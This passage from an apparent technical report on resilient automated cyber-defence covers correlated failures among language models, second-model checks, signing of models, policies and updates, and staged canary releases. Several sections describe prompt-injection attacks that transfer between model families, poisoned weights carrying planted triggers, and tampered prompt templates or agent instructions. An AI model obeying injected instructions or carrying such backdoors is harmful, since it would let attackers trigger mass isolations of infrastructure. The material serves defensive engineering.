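If the programs had failed independently at those rates, at least two would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. At least two failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can go wrong in borderline cases because computers have limited precision. The students had not copied one another, but some parts of the problem probably led them to make the same mistakes.

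Knight and Leveson's experiment covered only one small problem. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume the versions fail independently, not that it never works. Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it.

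Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether AI-written programs fail independently. They gave 224 problems to 12 models and let groups of the resulting programs vote. Voting among five programs raised the success rate from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all five came from the same model, voting captured only 24% of the possible improvement. Changing the instructions to the model made little difference. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, which are unusual inputs at the limits of what a program should handle. This is a bad sign for security because attackers look for such inputs.

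Using models from different companies protects against shared errors less than a buyer might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared language models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average across 71 models, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

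It is unclear whether models' failures will overlap more or less as the models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and neither tested products that defend infrastructure.

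### Asking a second model

An operator can require a second model to agree before automation takes a wide action, such as isolating every workstation in a region. Suppose an attacker wants to provoke a false isolation, and each attempt has a probability *p* of fooling the first model. If *r* is the probability that an attempt which fools the first model also fools the second, then

P(both) = *p* × *r*

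Suppose 10% of attempts fool the first model. If the second model is equally easy to fool and its errors are independent, only 1% of attempts fool both. If 60% of the attempts that fool the first model also fool the second, 6% fool both, and adding the second model removes 40% of the risk instead of 90%.

The difference grows when the attacker can try repeatedly. The table assumes that the attempts are independent and that each model misses 10% of real attacks, with the same overlap between their errors.

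| | One model | Two models, independent errors | Two models, *r* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt causes a false isolation | 10% | 1% | 6% |
| At least one of 20 attempts does | 88% | 18% | 71% |
| Automation fails to act on a real attack | 10% | 19% | 14% |

The last row shows the rule's drawback. Either model can now prevent the action, so automation misses more real attacks. It therefore makes sense to let one model isolate a single computer on its own, and to require the second model's agreement only when the action would affect many computers.

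Adding models reduces the risk slowly. If each additional model had a 60% chance of making the same error as all the previous ones, it would take six models to get the risk below 1%. The true number would probably be higher, because an input that has already caused errors in five models is likely to cause one in a sixth.

The 60% is illustrative but reasonable. In the malware experiment, a file that got past one detector got past another 41% to 59% of the time. That experiment measured missed attacks, however, and two models might overlap more or less when they raise false alarms. The 60% that Kim and colleagues found does not belong in this formula, because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A detector that can only answer "attack" or "harmless" has one wrong answer available, so any two detectors would score 100% on that measure.

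*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that suits detectors better. It divides the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. For the two detectors in the example, this gives 1/19, or 5%, if their errors are independent and 6/14, or 43%, if *r* is 60%. Four pairs of language models ranged from 2% to 47% on a set of difficult science questions, so an operator's choice of which two models to pair matters a great deal.

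The operator can estimate *r* for its own pair of models by running both on the same test cases. If the first model errs once in a hundred cases, 10,000 tests will produce about 100 errors to check against the second model's results, enough to distinguish an *r* of 60% from one of 10%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends repeating such measurements whenever a supplier updates a model, because different vendors may use the same data, base models and tests. But *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

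### What can differ between regions

Using different model families across segments offers the best protection against attacks automatically optimised for one model. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), attack text optimised on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family worked 25% to 36% of the time on a larger Qwen model, but less than 2% of the time on two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. It worked up to 7.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

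*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 44 attacks that had defeated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. An attack that defeats a very robust model probably exploits a weakness shared across model families. Running different families in different segments should therefore help less against the most capable attackers.

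Running **older versions** in some regions protects those regions from faults that arrive with a new version, but does little about blind spots that both versions share. In the malware experiment, training the two detectors on data from different years made no difference. Detectors also get worse with age. The adaptive attack succeeded with 79% of malware from the year after a detector's training and 95% of malware from three years after it. Keeping the previous version in some regions for a few weeks therefore seems more sensible than keeping it for years.

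**Simple rules** can check something the model does not use. For instance, the system could isolate a control-room workstation only if there is evidence that the workstation has contacted an address outside an approved list. A harmless message in a new format would not meet that condition, even if the model flagged it as suspicious. Engineers can also read a rule and work out when it will fail. But attackers can learn the rule too, and somebody has to keep the list of addresses current. The studies above compare models with one another, not with rules, so the case for rules rests more on this reasoning than on measurement.

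When a rule and a model give conflicting results, the system needs a safe default. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned signals red if its two programs gave different results. For automated isolation, the safer choice will often be to leave the equipment running and call a person. That default gives attackers a reason to cause conflicts, because they gain time while the person investigates.

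**Locally tuned thresholds** are the easiest option and probably the weakest. If the north isolates a machine at a score of 90% and the south at 97%, a harmless event that scores 93% will affect only the north, but one that scores 99% will affect both. The best detector in *PIDS-Bench* was often highly confident when it was wrong, and no reasonable threshold would have prevented those errors.

### Cost, weaker models and more to patch

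A second model costs money to license, connect and test. If the operator uses it only to check wide actions, it will run rarely, so running it should cost little. Putting different models in different regions costs more, because staff have to learn two systems and maintain both all the time.

The earlier example of twenty regions, in which the loss grows with the square of the number of regions that fail together, gives a rough idea of how much a second model would help. In that example, a single shared cause of failure led to an average loss of 4 region-days a year. Suppose that cause is a model running in every region, and the operator replaces it in ten regions with a second model that is just as likely to fail. If the two fail independently, the average loss falls by half, to about 2 region-days a year. If the second fails in 60% of the years in which the first does, the loss falls by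 only a fifth, to 3.2. The operator should therefore measure the overlap before paying for the second model.

A more serious objection is that some regions would get a worse model. Nogueira and colleagues found no combination of models that beat the best single one. It succeeded 98% of the time alone, and the strongest pair reached 97%. In the competition, attacks that worked on the weakest model never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks that worked on Opus often worked on the others too. A region with a weak model would therefore be vulnerable to ordinary attackers as well as many of the best ones. One answer is to run the strongest model in every region and use a second model only to check wide-reaching actions. An operator might still accept a weaker model in some regions to avoid losing all of them at once, but only if the difference in quality were small.

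Using two models also means two suppliers, two sets of updates and more software that an attacker could compromise. If the second model can only withhold agreement, an attacker who takes it over cannot order a mass isolation but can block one during a real attack. Staff therefore need a way to approve isolation without the second model's agreement, and the two suppliers should not share an update channel or administrator account.

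## Signing models, policies and updates

Giving each region its own update server limits how far an intruder who controls one server can reach. But the machines supplied by that server will still install whatever arrives unless they can check where it came from. Digital signatures let them do this. To sign a file, a vendor's software computes its hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The software then combines the hash with the vendor's secret signing key to produce the signature. Each device holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. If the check succeeds, somebody signed that exact file with the secret key, whichever server or memory stick delivered it.

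### What needs a signature

In each of the four incidents described earlier, the machines received a harmful data file, policy or command, not a new version of a program. Attackers can use the same routes, so data files need the same protection as code.

| Item | What an attacker could do by altering or forging it |
|---|---|
| Software | Run any program on the device |
| Model weights | Plant a trigger, or blind the model to one kind of attack |
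| Detection rules | Make a harmless program look like malware |
| Policy file | Lower the score required for isolation from 99% to 9% |
| Instructions for an AI agent | Tell it to treat the attacker's address as approved |
| Command to release | Send a genuine file to every region at once |

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice in which companies sign the weights or the packaged program but leave the templates, which wrap text around each request to the model, open to editing. The paper's attack works through those templates, so every signature stays valid. Signing the whole bundle and checking the signature when the model runs prevents the attack.

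The release command is easy to overlook because the file it sends may be genuine. A signed command can specify the file's hash, the group of machines and the earliest installation time. An intruder on the update server then cannot send a file approved for ten test machines to 3,000 substations.

Some commands now come from AI models, which act by sending "tool calls" to other software. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that two of four AI vendors sign these calls, or the reasoning behind them, in some form. Anthropic's signatures let its own systems confirm that its model Claude produced a piece of reasoning, but they don't give outsiders independent proof. An operator that wants its equipment to check where an order came from will probably have to sign the order in its own orchestrator.

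### How The Update Framework checks a release

If a vendor only signs each file separately, an attacker who cannot forge a signature can still send an old, genuine file with a known security hole, or hold back new files without the device detecting it. The Update Framework (TUF) is a public specification that guards against both attacks. It grew out of work by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software.

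TUF divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys.

| Role | What it signs | Main attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that devices should trust for every role | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file | A forged file |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | A mismatched set of genuine files, or an old list replayed |
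| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot, with a short expiry date | Updates withheld, or an old snapshot replayed |

Suppose a substation checks for a new isolation policy.

1. The device starts from the root file that its maker installed and looks for a newer one. It accepts a replacement only if enough of the old keys and enough of the new keys have signed it.
2. It downloads the timestamp file, which an automatic process signs again at short intervals. If the newest copy it can get has expired, someone may be withholding updates, so the device stops and reports the problem.
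3. It downloads the snapshot, compares it with the hash in the timestamp file, and rejects it if any version number has gone down.
4. It downloads the targets list and checks it against the snapshot.
5. It downloads the policy, stopping at the listed size, and compares its hash with the one in the targets list.

The device also checks the signatures on every list. If any step fails, it keeps its current policy and can try again later.

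Mismatched sets matter for automated defence because models and policies depend on each other. Suppose a new model scores threats from 0 to 1,000 where the old one used 0 to 100, and the new policy raises the threshold for isolation from 90 to 900. An attacker who delivers the new model but holds back the new policy leaves the threshold at 90, so the software starts isolating machines with low threat scores, even though both files are genuine. The snapshot prevents this by specifying which versions belong together, even when separate teams sign the model and the policy.

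The timestamp key has to stay on a connected server, where an intruder might steal it. TUF's *Roles and metadata* explains that the snapshot has a separate key partly so that the operator can keep that one offline. A thief with only the timestamp key can hide new releases for a while but cannot approve a file. If an attacker controls the network, TUF cannot force an update through, and the device can only detect that updates have stopped.

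### A release key for each region

The targets role can delegate the signing of files whose names match a pattern to another role. The utility could let its northern release team sign anything under "north/" and its southern team anything under "south/". Southern substations would request only files under "south/" and reject any signed only by the northern team. A security company could use "hospitals/" and "power/" in the same way. To revoke a team's key, the central office signs a new list that leaves it out.

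But delegation doesn't reduce the power of the central keys. Under the specification, devices still trust a role after it has delegated, so whoever holds the central targets keys can sign a file for the south directly or give the south a new release key. In the utility's inventory, the northern key would have a reach of 1,500 substations and the central keys 3,000.

### Two sources that must agree

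Uptane, the version of TUF for vehicles, makes a device check two separate repositories. The Image repository holds the software and signed lists of its hashes. The Director repository specifies which software each vehicle should install. The Director has to respond to each vehicle individually and immediately, so it runs automatically, with its keys online. People control the Image repository, update it less often and can keep its keys offline.

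A car's main computer checks that the Director's description of an update matches the Image repository's before it installs anything. An intruder who controls only the Director can therefore choose among genuine files but cannot introduce a new one, and one who controls only the Image repository cannot order a car to install anything. The standard suggests that the approach could also suit medical devices.

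Some small controllers in a car lack the computing power or memory to check both sources. Uptane lets them verify only the Director's list and rely on the main computer for the rest. An intruder who controlled both the Director and the main computer could presumably install anything on those controllers. A substation with one capable gateway and many simple relays would have the same weakness.

### The arithmetic of several keys

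Under a *threshold signature rule*, a device accepts a change only if a set number of separate keys have signed it. If there are *n* keys, the rule requires *m* of them, and a thief obtains each with probability *p*, the chance of a forged release is

P(forged) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *m* to *n*

For two of three keys at 1% each, this gives

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

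which is about one thirty-third of the risk with a single key. Higher thresholds reduce the risk further but make it more likely that the operator will lose too many keys to sign anything. The table assumes a 1% chance of theft and a 1% chance of loss for each key in a given year.

| Rule | Chance of a forged release | Chance that too few keys remain |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 1% | 1% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
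| Three of three | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Two of three, all in one cloud account | 1% | 1% |

The last row assumes that the account has a 1% chance of compromise and a 1% chance of becoming inaccessible. Whoever controls it has all three keys, so the threshold no longer helps. Even if only one tenth of key thefts have a common cause that exposes all three, the chance of a forged release is about 0.12%, four times the figure for independent keys. An auditor should therefore ask where the keys are, who can reset access to them and whether their holders use the same login service, as well as how many there are.

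The signature threshold for the root role matters most, because root keys can replace all the others. Foundries.io, a commercial service for updating connected devices, requires two signatures for production releases by default but only one for the root role, according to the manual page *fioctl keys tuf updates set-threshold*. If a customer kept those defaults, an attacker who stole one root key could remove the two-signature requirement.

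### Requiring a region to countersign

The utility can require a second signature from each region, so that the central keys alone cannot authorise a policy for any substation. The central team signs a new policy and sends it to both regions. Northern staff try it on their own test equipment and, if satisfied, sign the same file with a key that never leaves the north. Each substation accepts the policy only if it has both the central signature and the signature of the substation's own region.

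If a release needs two of the three central keys and the regional key has a 1% chance of being stolen, the chance of a forged release in the north is 0.03% × 1%, or about 0.0003%. If the central keys all sit in one account, the chance rises to 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. Both figures assume that the regional key is kept separate from the central keys and that someone in the region inspects the file before signing it. A script that countersigns whatever headquarters sends would not protect against an intruder at headquarters.

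*Multi-role delegations* (Kuppusamy, Awwad and colleagues, 2016) proposed an extension to TUF, since accepted, under which a release counts only if several roles have signed the same hash and length. But the central targets role signs the list that contains this rule, so the holders of the central keys could delete the rule. *Artemis* (Moore, Kuppusamy and Cappos, 2023) describes an alternative in which a file on the device lists the repositories that must agree. The holders of the central keys cannot change that file, provided that the region controls how it reaches the device. If headquarters distributes the file to everyone, the utility has recreated a shared authority.

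Support for TUF features varies between software libraries. The documentation of Amazon's *tough 0.22.0*, a library for checking TUF releases, lists delegated roles and agreement between repositories as not yet supported. TUF's own Go library includes an example of agreement between repositories.

Moore and colleagues also examined 29 past attacks on systems that distribute software. By their assessment, ordinary signatures and encrypted connections would have prevented none of them. TUF would have prevented four with its targets key online and 17 with that key offline. Requiring at least two roles and repositories to agree would have prevented all 29. They were evaluating their own design, and they acknowledge that setting every threshold above one is impractical for some users. They left out attacks that happen before a file reaches the repository.

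The main drawback of countersigning is delay. If a region's only qualified signer is on holiday, the region stays on the old version, so each region needs several signers and its own threshold for how many of them must sign.

### Signing AI models

A model may consist of many large files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing tool computes a hash for every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. If a weight or setting is changed afterwards, the hash of its file no longer matches the one in the manifest.

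Sigstore, a free signing service, lets people sign using an existing account instead of a long-lived key. The signer logs in, receives a temporary key tied to the account and records the signature in a public log, which the verification process checks. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) says this method greatly reduces the work of managing keys. However, anyone who takes over the account can sign, so the login service belongs in the inventory.

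Sigstore's central log is another shared dependency. In the mailing-list exchange *Best practices for signature verifcation*, Josefsson (2026) agreed that Sigstore relies on the log but did not consider this a major problem, because independent monitors and witnesses watch it. They may detect a log that is being run dishonestly, but they cannot keep it available. Operators who need to work in isolation can avoid the log by using ordinary key pairs, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) model-signing specification also supports.

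Version 1.0 of the signing software came out in April 2025 and, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), works with models of any format or size. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF and its partners have also worked on adding signatures to Kaggle, Google's model hub, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labels the software as alpha, an early stage of development.

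Far fewer users check the signatures. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, studied KServe, a widely used platform for running models. In its usual setup, KServe downloads the weights from online storage each time a model starts and does not verify them. Users have to add their own check. Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, has proposed building one in. A separate check after the download added up to 53% to the delivery time, but computing the hash during the download added less than 0.1%, so speed is not a good reason to reject the proposal.

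A user who checks the developer's signature may still run a different file from the one it covers. Many people run quantised models, which are smaller copies that store each weight with less precision, and third parties often make these copies. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of such copies. None recorded enough about how its publisher made the copies for an outsider to recreate them and compare the results.

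The copies are often reproducible if the settings used to make them are known. In a trial on four collections, Liu and Tsai could not recreate any of the main 4-bit files from the published information. Once they worked out two missing settings, they recreated seven of eight files exactly. An infrastructure operator can avoid the problem by making its own smaller copy from the signed weights, signing that copy and having its machines check the signature whenever they load the model.

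### What a valid signature cannot show

In 2020, attackers inserted malicious code into an update for SolarWinds' network-management software, Orion, before the company signed it. Customers' machines accepted the update because its signature was valid. Requiring signatures from more keys would not have helped if every signer had approved the same tampered file. The Uptane standard explicitly excludes from its scope malware inside a trusted package and attacks on the systems that build software.

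Other tools cover part of that gap. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* cites SolarWinds among the incidents that motivated provenance frameworks such as SLSA, which keep a signed record of who built a program, with what instructions and from which components. For vehicles, the Uptane community has endorsed Scudo, which adds supply-chain checks (NYU Secure Systems Lab's *Uptane Community Endorses Scudo as Automotive Software Supply Chain Security Solution* (2023)).

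For a stronger check, a second party can build the program from its source code and compare the result with the vendor's version. Liu and Tsai note that over 96% of the packages in one version of the Linux system Debian produce identical files when rebuilt. If a region's signer rebuilt each update before countersigning, attackers who tampered with the vendor's build system would have to tamper with the region's as well. Rebuilding would not catch malicious code already in the source.

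It helps even less with AI models. Honestly converting a poisoned model produces exactly the file the poisoner intended. The vendor's signature on that file would also be valid, because signing does not test for planted triggers or blind spots.

A signature proves that someone signed a file with a particular key and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the file is safe or that the key's owner meant to sign it. CrowdStrike's faulty rules of July 2024 were authentic. An operator can detect that kind of fault only by watching how a release behaves once machines start using it.

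### Lost and stolen keys

If a thief obtains fewer keys than the threshold requires, the holders of the root keys publish a new root file without the stolen keys. Devices that were offline can catch up by processing each intermediate version in order. If one root file requires two signatures and its successor requires three, the successor needs signatures from two keys listed in the old file and three listed in the new one.

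Someone with stolen keys can also mount a *fast-forward attack*, raising the version numbers so high that devices reject every later release as out of date. To recover, the operator replaces the timestamp and snapshot keys, which makes devices discard the version numbers they had stored for those roles.

According to TUF's specification, safe recovery is nearly impossible if attackers obtain enough root keys to meet the threshold, and the operator should assume that they have taken over the affected machines. Losing too many root keys is less dangerous. Devices keep running, but the operator can no longer replace keys, and updates stop when the root file expires. In either case, staff have to install a new root file by some other route, which may mean visiting every site. A utility that can visit 50 substations a day would need 60 days to reach all 3,000. If each region had a separate repository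 with its own root keys, losing one region's keys would require 1,500 visits instead.

A revocation also has to reach the device, so an attacker who blocks the connection can keep a stolen key in use until the device's current root file expires. Short expiry dates limit this, but they conflict with the Australian Signals Directorate's goal of running vital equipment in isolation for three months. A region with its own repository and timestamp key can still issue fresh lists while it is cut off.

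Revoking a signing key in an emergency can disable a program across the whole fleet. If machines check signatures every time a program starts, revoking the key that signed the current version could cause the program to fail to start as machines restart. Unless an attacker is already using the key, the operator should first sign the current version with a new key, confirm that machines have received the new signature, and only then revoke the old key.

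## Staged releases and canaries

A short trial on a few hundred machines would have exposed the faulty rules CrowdStrike released in July 2024, though signature checks would not have stopped them. According to CrowdStrike, a computer that loaded the rules crashed the next time Windows reported one program passing a message to another.

A *staged release* makes such a trial part of every change. The operator first sends the change to a small group of machines, called *canaries* after the birds miners once carried to detect poisonous gas. The operator watches these machines for a set period, the *bake time*, then sends the change to successively larger groups, waiting and checking after each.

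### The procedure

Suppose the utility with 3,000 substations has one control computer at each and wants to replace the model that decides when to isolate them. The group sizes and waiting times below are only illustrations.

1. Engineers test the new model offline. They replay several months of recorded activity through it, including past attacks and harmless events that resemble attacks, such as a night of software upgrades. They use the exact files they mean to release, on the same kinds of computer that will run them.
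2. For two weeks the new model runs in *shadow*. It scores live activity alongside the old model, and the system records its decisions without carrying them out. Engineers then look at the cases in which the two models disagreed.
3. The utility releases the model to 30 canary substations, which now act on its decisions, and waits three days.
4. Engineers compare the canaries with similar substations that still use the old model.
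5. If the results are good, the utility widens the release to 300 northern substations for three days, then to the rest of the north for a week. It repeats these two steps in the south.
6. At any point, the release system halts or reverses the release by itself if a signal crosses a limit that the engineers set beforehand.

The whole sequence takes about a month, which is tolerable for most changes but too slow for fixing a security hole that attackers are already using.

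Running in shadow suits defensive models particularly well because most of the harm they can do comes from their actions. But it does not prevent crashes, because a program that cannot read a file will crash whether or not anyone carries out its decisions. CrowdStrike's faulty rules would have crashed a computer in shadow too. The utility should therefore install the shadow copy in stages as well, or run it on separate computers that receive a copy of the data. Shadow running also can't show what happens after an action, such as an engineer restarting an isolated computer and setting off another alert.

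Rolling back an update is hard when a crashed device cannot fetch a corrected file, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage. A device can avoid this by storing the old version and returning to it on its own if the new one crashes twice in a row. The utility also has to roll back interdependent files together. With the mismatched scoring scales described earlier, if the utility restored the old model but kept the new policy, the detector would never isolate anything, because no score could reach the threshold.

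### Which signals to watch

| Signal | What it can reveal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and missing reports | A file the program cannot read | A network fault also silences machines |
| Blocks or isolations per hour | A model or policy that acts too readily | A real attack raises the number too |
| A fall in detections | A model that has stopped noticing attacks | The day may simply be quiet |
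| Disagreement with the old version | Changed judgements, before they cause harm | A better model should sometimes disagree |
| Processor and memory use | A program that will fail when busy | The canaries may not be busy |
| Complaints and manual releases | Harm that the other measurements miss | Complaints come late, and people who are locked out may be unable to send them |

Missing reports deserve as much attention as bad ones, because a crashed computer sends no reports. A release system that counts only reported errors could classify a group of canaries as healthy when they have stopped reporting.

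Watching only for crashes would also have missed half of the Cloudflare failure of November 2025, because the older proxy kept running but gave wrong scores. A sudden change in the distribution of scores, or in the number of blocked visitors, would have revealed the problem.

Engineers should compare the canaries with machines running the old version at the same time, rather than with the canaries' own record from the day before. An attack that begins during the trial will raise isolations in both groups, but a faulty model will raise them only among the canaries.

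Small canary groups reveal crashes well but often miss moderate changes in a rate. Suppose the old model isolates one computer in 1,000 each day, which is an average of 0.3 isolations a day among 300 canaries. If the release halts whenever three or more isolations occur in one day, a new model with the same rate will cause a false halt on about 0.4% of days. A model that isolates ten times as often will cause a halt on 58% of days, so the release will probably halt within two or three days. A model that isolates twice as often will cause a halt on only 2% of days.

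To detect that doubling with a 5% risk of each kind of error, the engineers would need to watch 300 canaries for about eight weeks. If they ran the model in shadow on all 3,000 computers, they would have enough data in less than a week, and its mistakes would harm no one. It therefore makes sense to use the shadow stage to study the model's judgement, and the canary stage mainly to find crashes, gross errors and unforeseen consequences.

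The timing of disagreements matters as much as their number. Forty extra isolations spread over two weeks would be a nuisance, but forty within a minute, all after the same harmless event, would suggest that the model could isolate most of the fleet the next time that event occurs everywhere.

### How many canaries, and which ones

If a fault affects a share *p* of the machines, the chance that *n* randomly chosen canaries all escape it is

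P(no failures) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If *n* canaries run without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Canaries without a failure | Fault rate could still be as high as | Failures this would cause among 100,000 machines |
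|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Finding a fault that hits one machine in 1,000 takes about 3,000 canaries, which is every substation the utility has. Only a vendor with many customers can run a trial that large. The utility doesn't need one, because a fault that rare would disable about three of its substations. To limit the blast radius, canaries only have to find faults that hit many machines, and 50 canaries will miss a fault that affects one machine in ten only 0.5% of the time.

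The calculation assumes that faults strike at random, and many don't. A driver may fail on one model of network card, or a policy may misread the alarm format of one manufacturer. If a hardware type makes up 2% of the fleet, the chance that 50 random canaries include none of it is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

If 50 randomly chosen canaries include no machine of a rare type, the operator could see all 50 stay healthy, widen the release and lose every machine of that type. In a hospital group, those might be the computers attached to the scanners. If the fleet has ten such types, 50 random canaries would include all ten less than 1% of the time. Deliberately picking one of each takes only ten canaries and leaves 40 for the rest of the fleet.

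Choosing canaries by machine type helps even more when a fault affects only some machines of a type. If a fault affects one in ten machines of a type that makes up 2% of the fleet, it affects one in 500 machines overall. Finding it with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 randomly chosen canaries, but only 29 of the right type.

Canaries should come from every hardware type, sector and region. Regions may differ in their suppliers, settings or the language of their system messages, and hospitals run programs that power companies don't. Covering every combination is usually impractical, since ten types, three sectors and five regions make 150 combinations. An operator can make sure that each type, sector and region has at least one canary, then add the combinations whose failure would do the most harm.

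Canaries get each update first and are the most exposed to a faulty one, so the choice of canaries should also take account of what happens if they fail. One of three workstations on a ward is a reasonable canary, provided that the nurses know about it and can use the other two. The only workstation in an operating theatre is not suitable, so the operator needs an identical one in a test room instead.

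### What CrowdStrike and Cloudflare changed

By August 2024, CrowdStrike had added stages to the release of its detection rules. New rules go to canaries first, then to successively wider deployment rings. The company waits after each promotion, watches for crashes, performance problems and jumps in false detections, and rolls the rules back if it finds any. If the first ring had contained one in a thousand of the machines that crashed in July, the fault would have stopped 8,500 computers instead of 8.5 million.

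CrowdStrike also improved its automated offline tests, which originally used only 12 fixed cases. The new tests put a specific value, not just a wildcard, in every field of every rule type. The company also now tests each new rule individually instead of relying on the test for its rule type.

Staged releases can still miss a latent defect, because canaries reveal only the faults that a release triggers. CrowdStrike had released the faulty sensor version in stages, but the defect stayed hidden because no rule yet used the 21st input. Releasing the rules in stages too would have exposed it.

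Customers can now choose where and when they receive new rules. This lets a hospital wait until others have tried them. But if every hospital waits, none will be among the canaries, and a fault that affects only hospital software will first appear when all the hospitals receive the rules together. A vendor can avoid this by staging the release within the late group too, and by recruiting a few hospitals with spare equipment to receive the rules early.

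Cloudflare took longer to make the equivalent change. It already released software to its own employees first and then to growing shares of its customers, but it sent settings to its whole network at once, through a system called Quicksilver that reached 90% of its servers within seconds. On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the bot-file outage, another settings change cut off 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites.

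Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes the reforms, which the company completed in April 2026. A new system called Snapstone packages a settings change, releases it gradually, monitors the results and reverses it automatically if they are bad. Teams can use it for any kind of setting, including data files like the one that failed in November. The company also changed how its programs respond to bad files. If the bot detector cannot read a new file, it keeps the old one, or lets traffic through if it has none.

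Cloudflare now runs some services as separate copies for different groups of customers. Workers, which runs customers' own programs, has several copies, including one only for free customers. New versions go to that copy first and reach the most critical groups last and more slowly. Cloudflare says a faulty version would now affect only a small percentage of its free customers before the system reversed it.

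Releasing an update to free customers first limits the damage, but free customers are not a representative sample. A fault in a feature that only large companies use will pass through this first stage unnoticed. The gradual rollout to paying customers therefore matters as much as the first stage and needs its own canaries.

The programme covers "most cases" of internal changes to settings, so an auditor would want to know which changes still go everywhere at once. The evidence that it works is mostly Cloudflare's own reasoning about what would have happened in November. Cloudflare reports more than 50 releases of Workers in one week but not how many the system halted, which would be better evidence. Releasing so often also means that the stages of one release overlap with those of the next, so when errors rise, engineers have to work out which release caused them.

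### A staged change that failed after three months

The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 is the strongest evidence against relying on canaries. It began with a change that Microsoft had released in stages over several weeks with no sign of trouble.

The change was a Windows fix for Microsoft's network gateways, the servers through which customers connect to its email service, Exchange Online, and many of its other office products. The fix had a latent defect that appeared when a server was very busy. Many tasks queued for the same internal resource, and the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. According to Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), load tests had missed the defect because they tended to use different traffic and weaker hardware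 with fewer cores.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Microsoft begins to release the fix in stages |
| 12 November, 01:07 | Traffic from Teams, the chat and meeting service, moves to the gateway that serves email |
| 16:20 | Gateway servers begin to fail as North American traffic peaks |
| 19:20 | Engineers conclude that the problem is missing servers, not extra traffic |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers begin to install an update that restores the old code |
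| 16:10 | The main disruption ends |

Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report*, published on 20 November 2026, says that reduced capacity, the move of Teams traffic and the North American peak together triggered the defect. Without the defect, the gateways could have handled all three at once.

Clubic's *Après la panne d’Outlook Microsoft confirme que certains e-mails ne sont jamais* reports that Microsoft's automation responded to a routing fault in the eastern United States by transferring all Teams traffic worldwide, not only the traffic from the affected region. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service while Microsoft installed a newer version of its software, according to the final report, cited in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. This routine release therefore helped to expose the defect in an earlier one. Early accounts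 had attributed the reduced capacity to an unrelated fault on the previous day.

When a server stopped responding, the traffic system sent its users to the servers that still worked. If a share *f* of the servers has failed and the rest divide the traffic evenly, each of them carries

1 / (1 − *f*)

times its normal load. With 14% of servers missing, that is 1.16 times. With half missing it is twice, and with 80% missing it is five times. Every failure therefore made the next more likely. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Lamanna's first account applied this figure to the whole gateway, but the final report applies it to North America.

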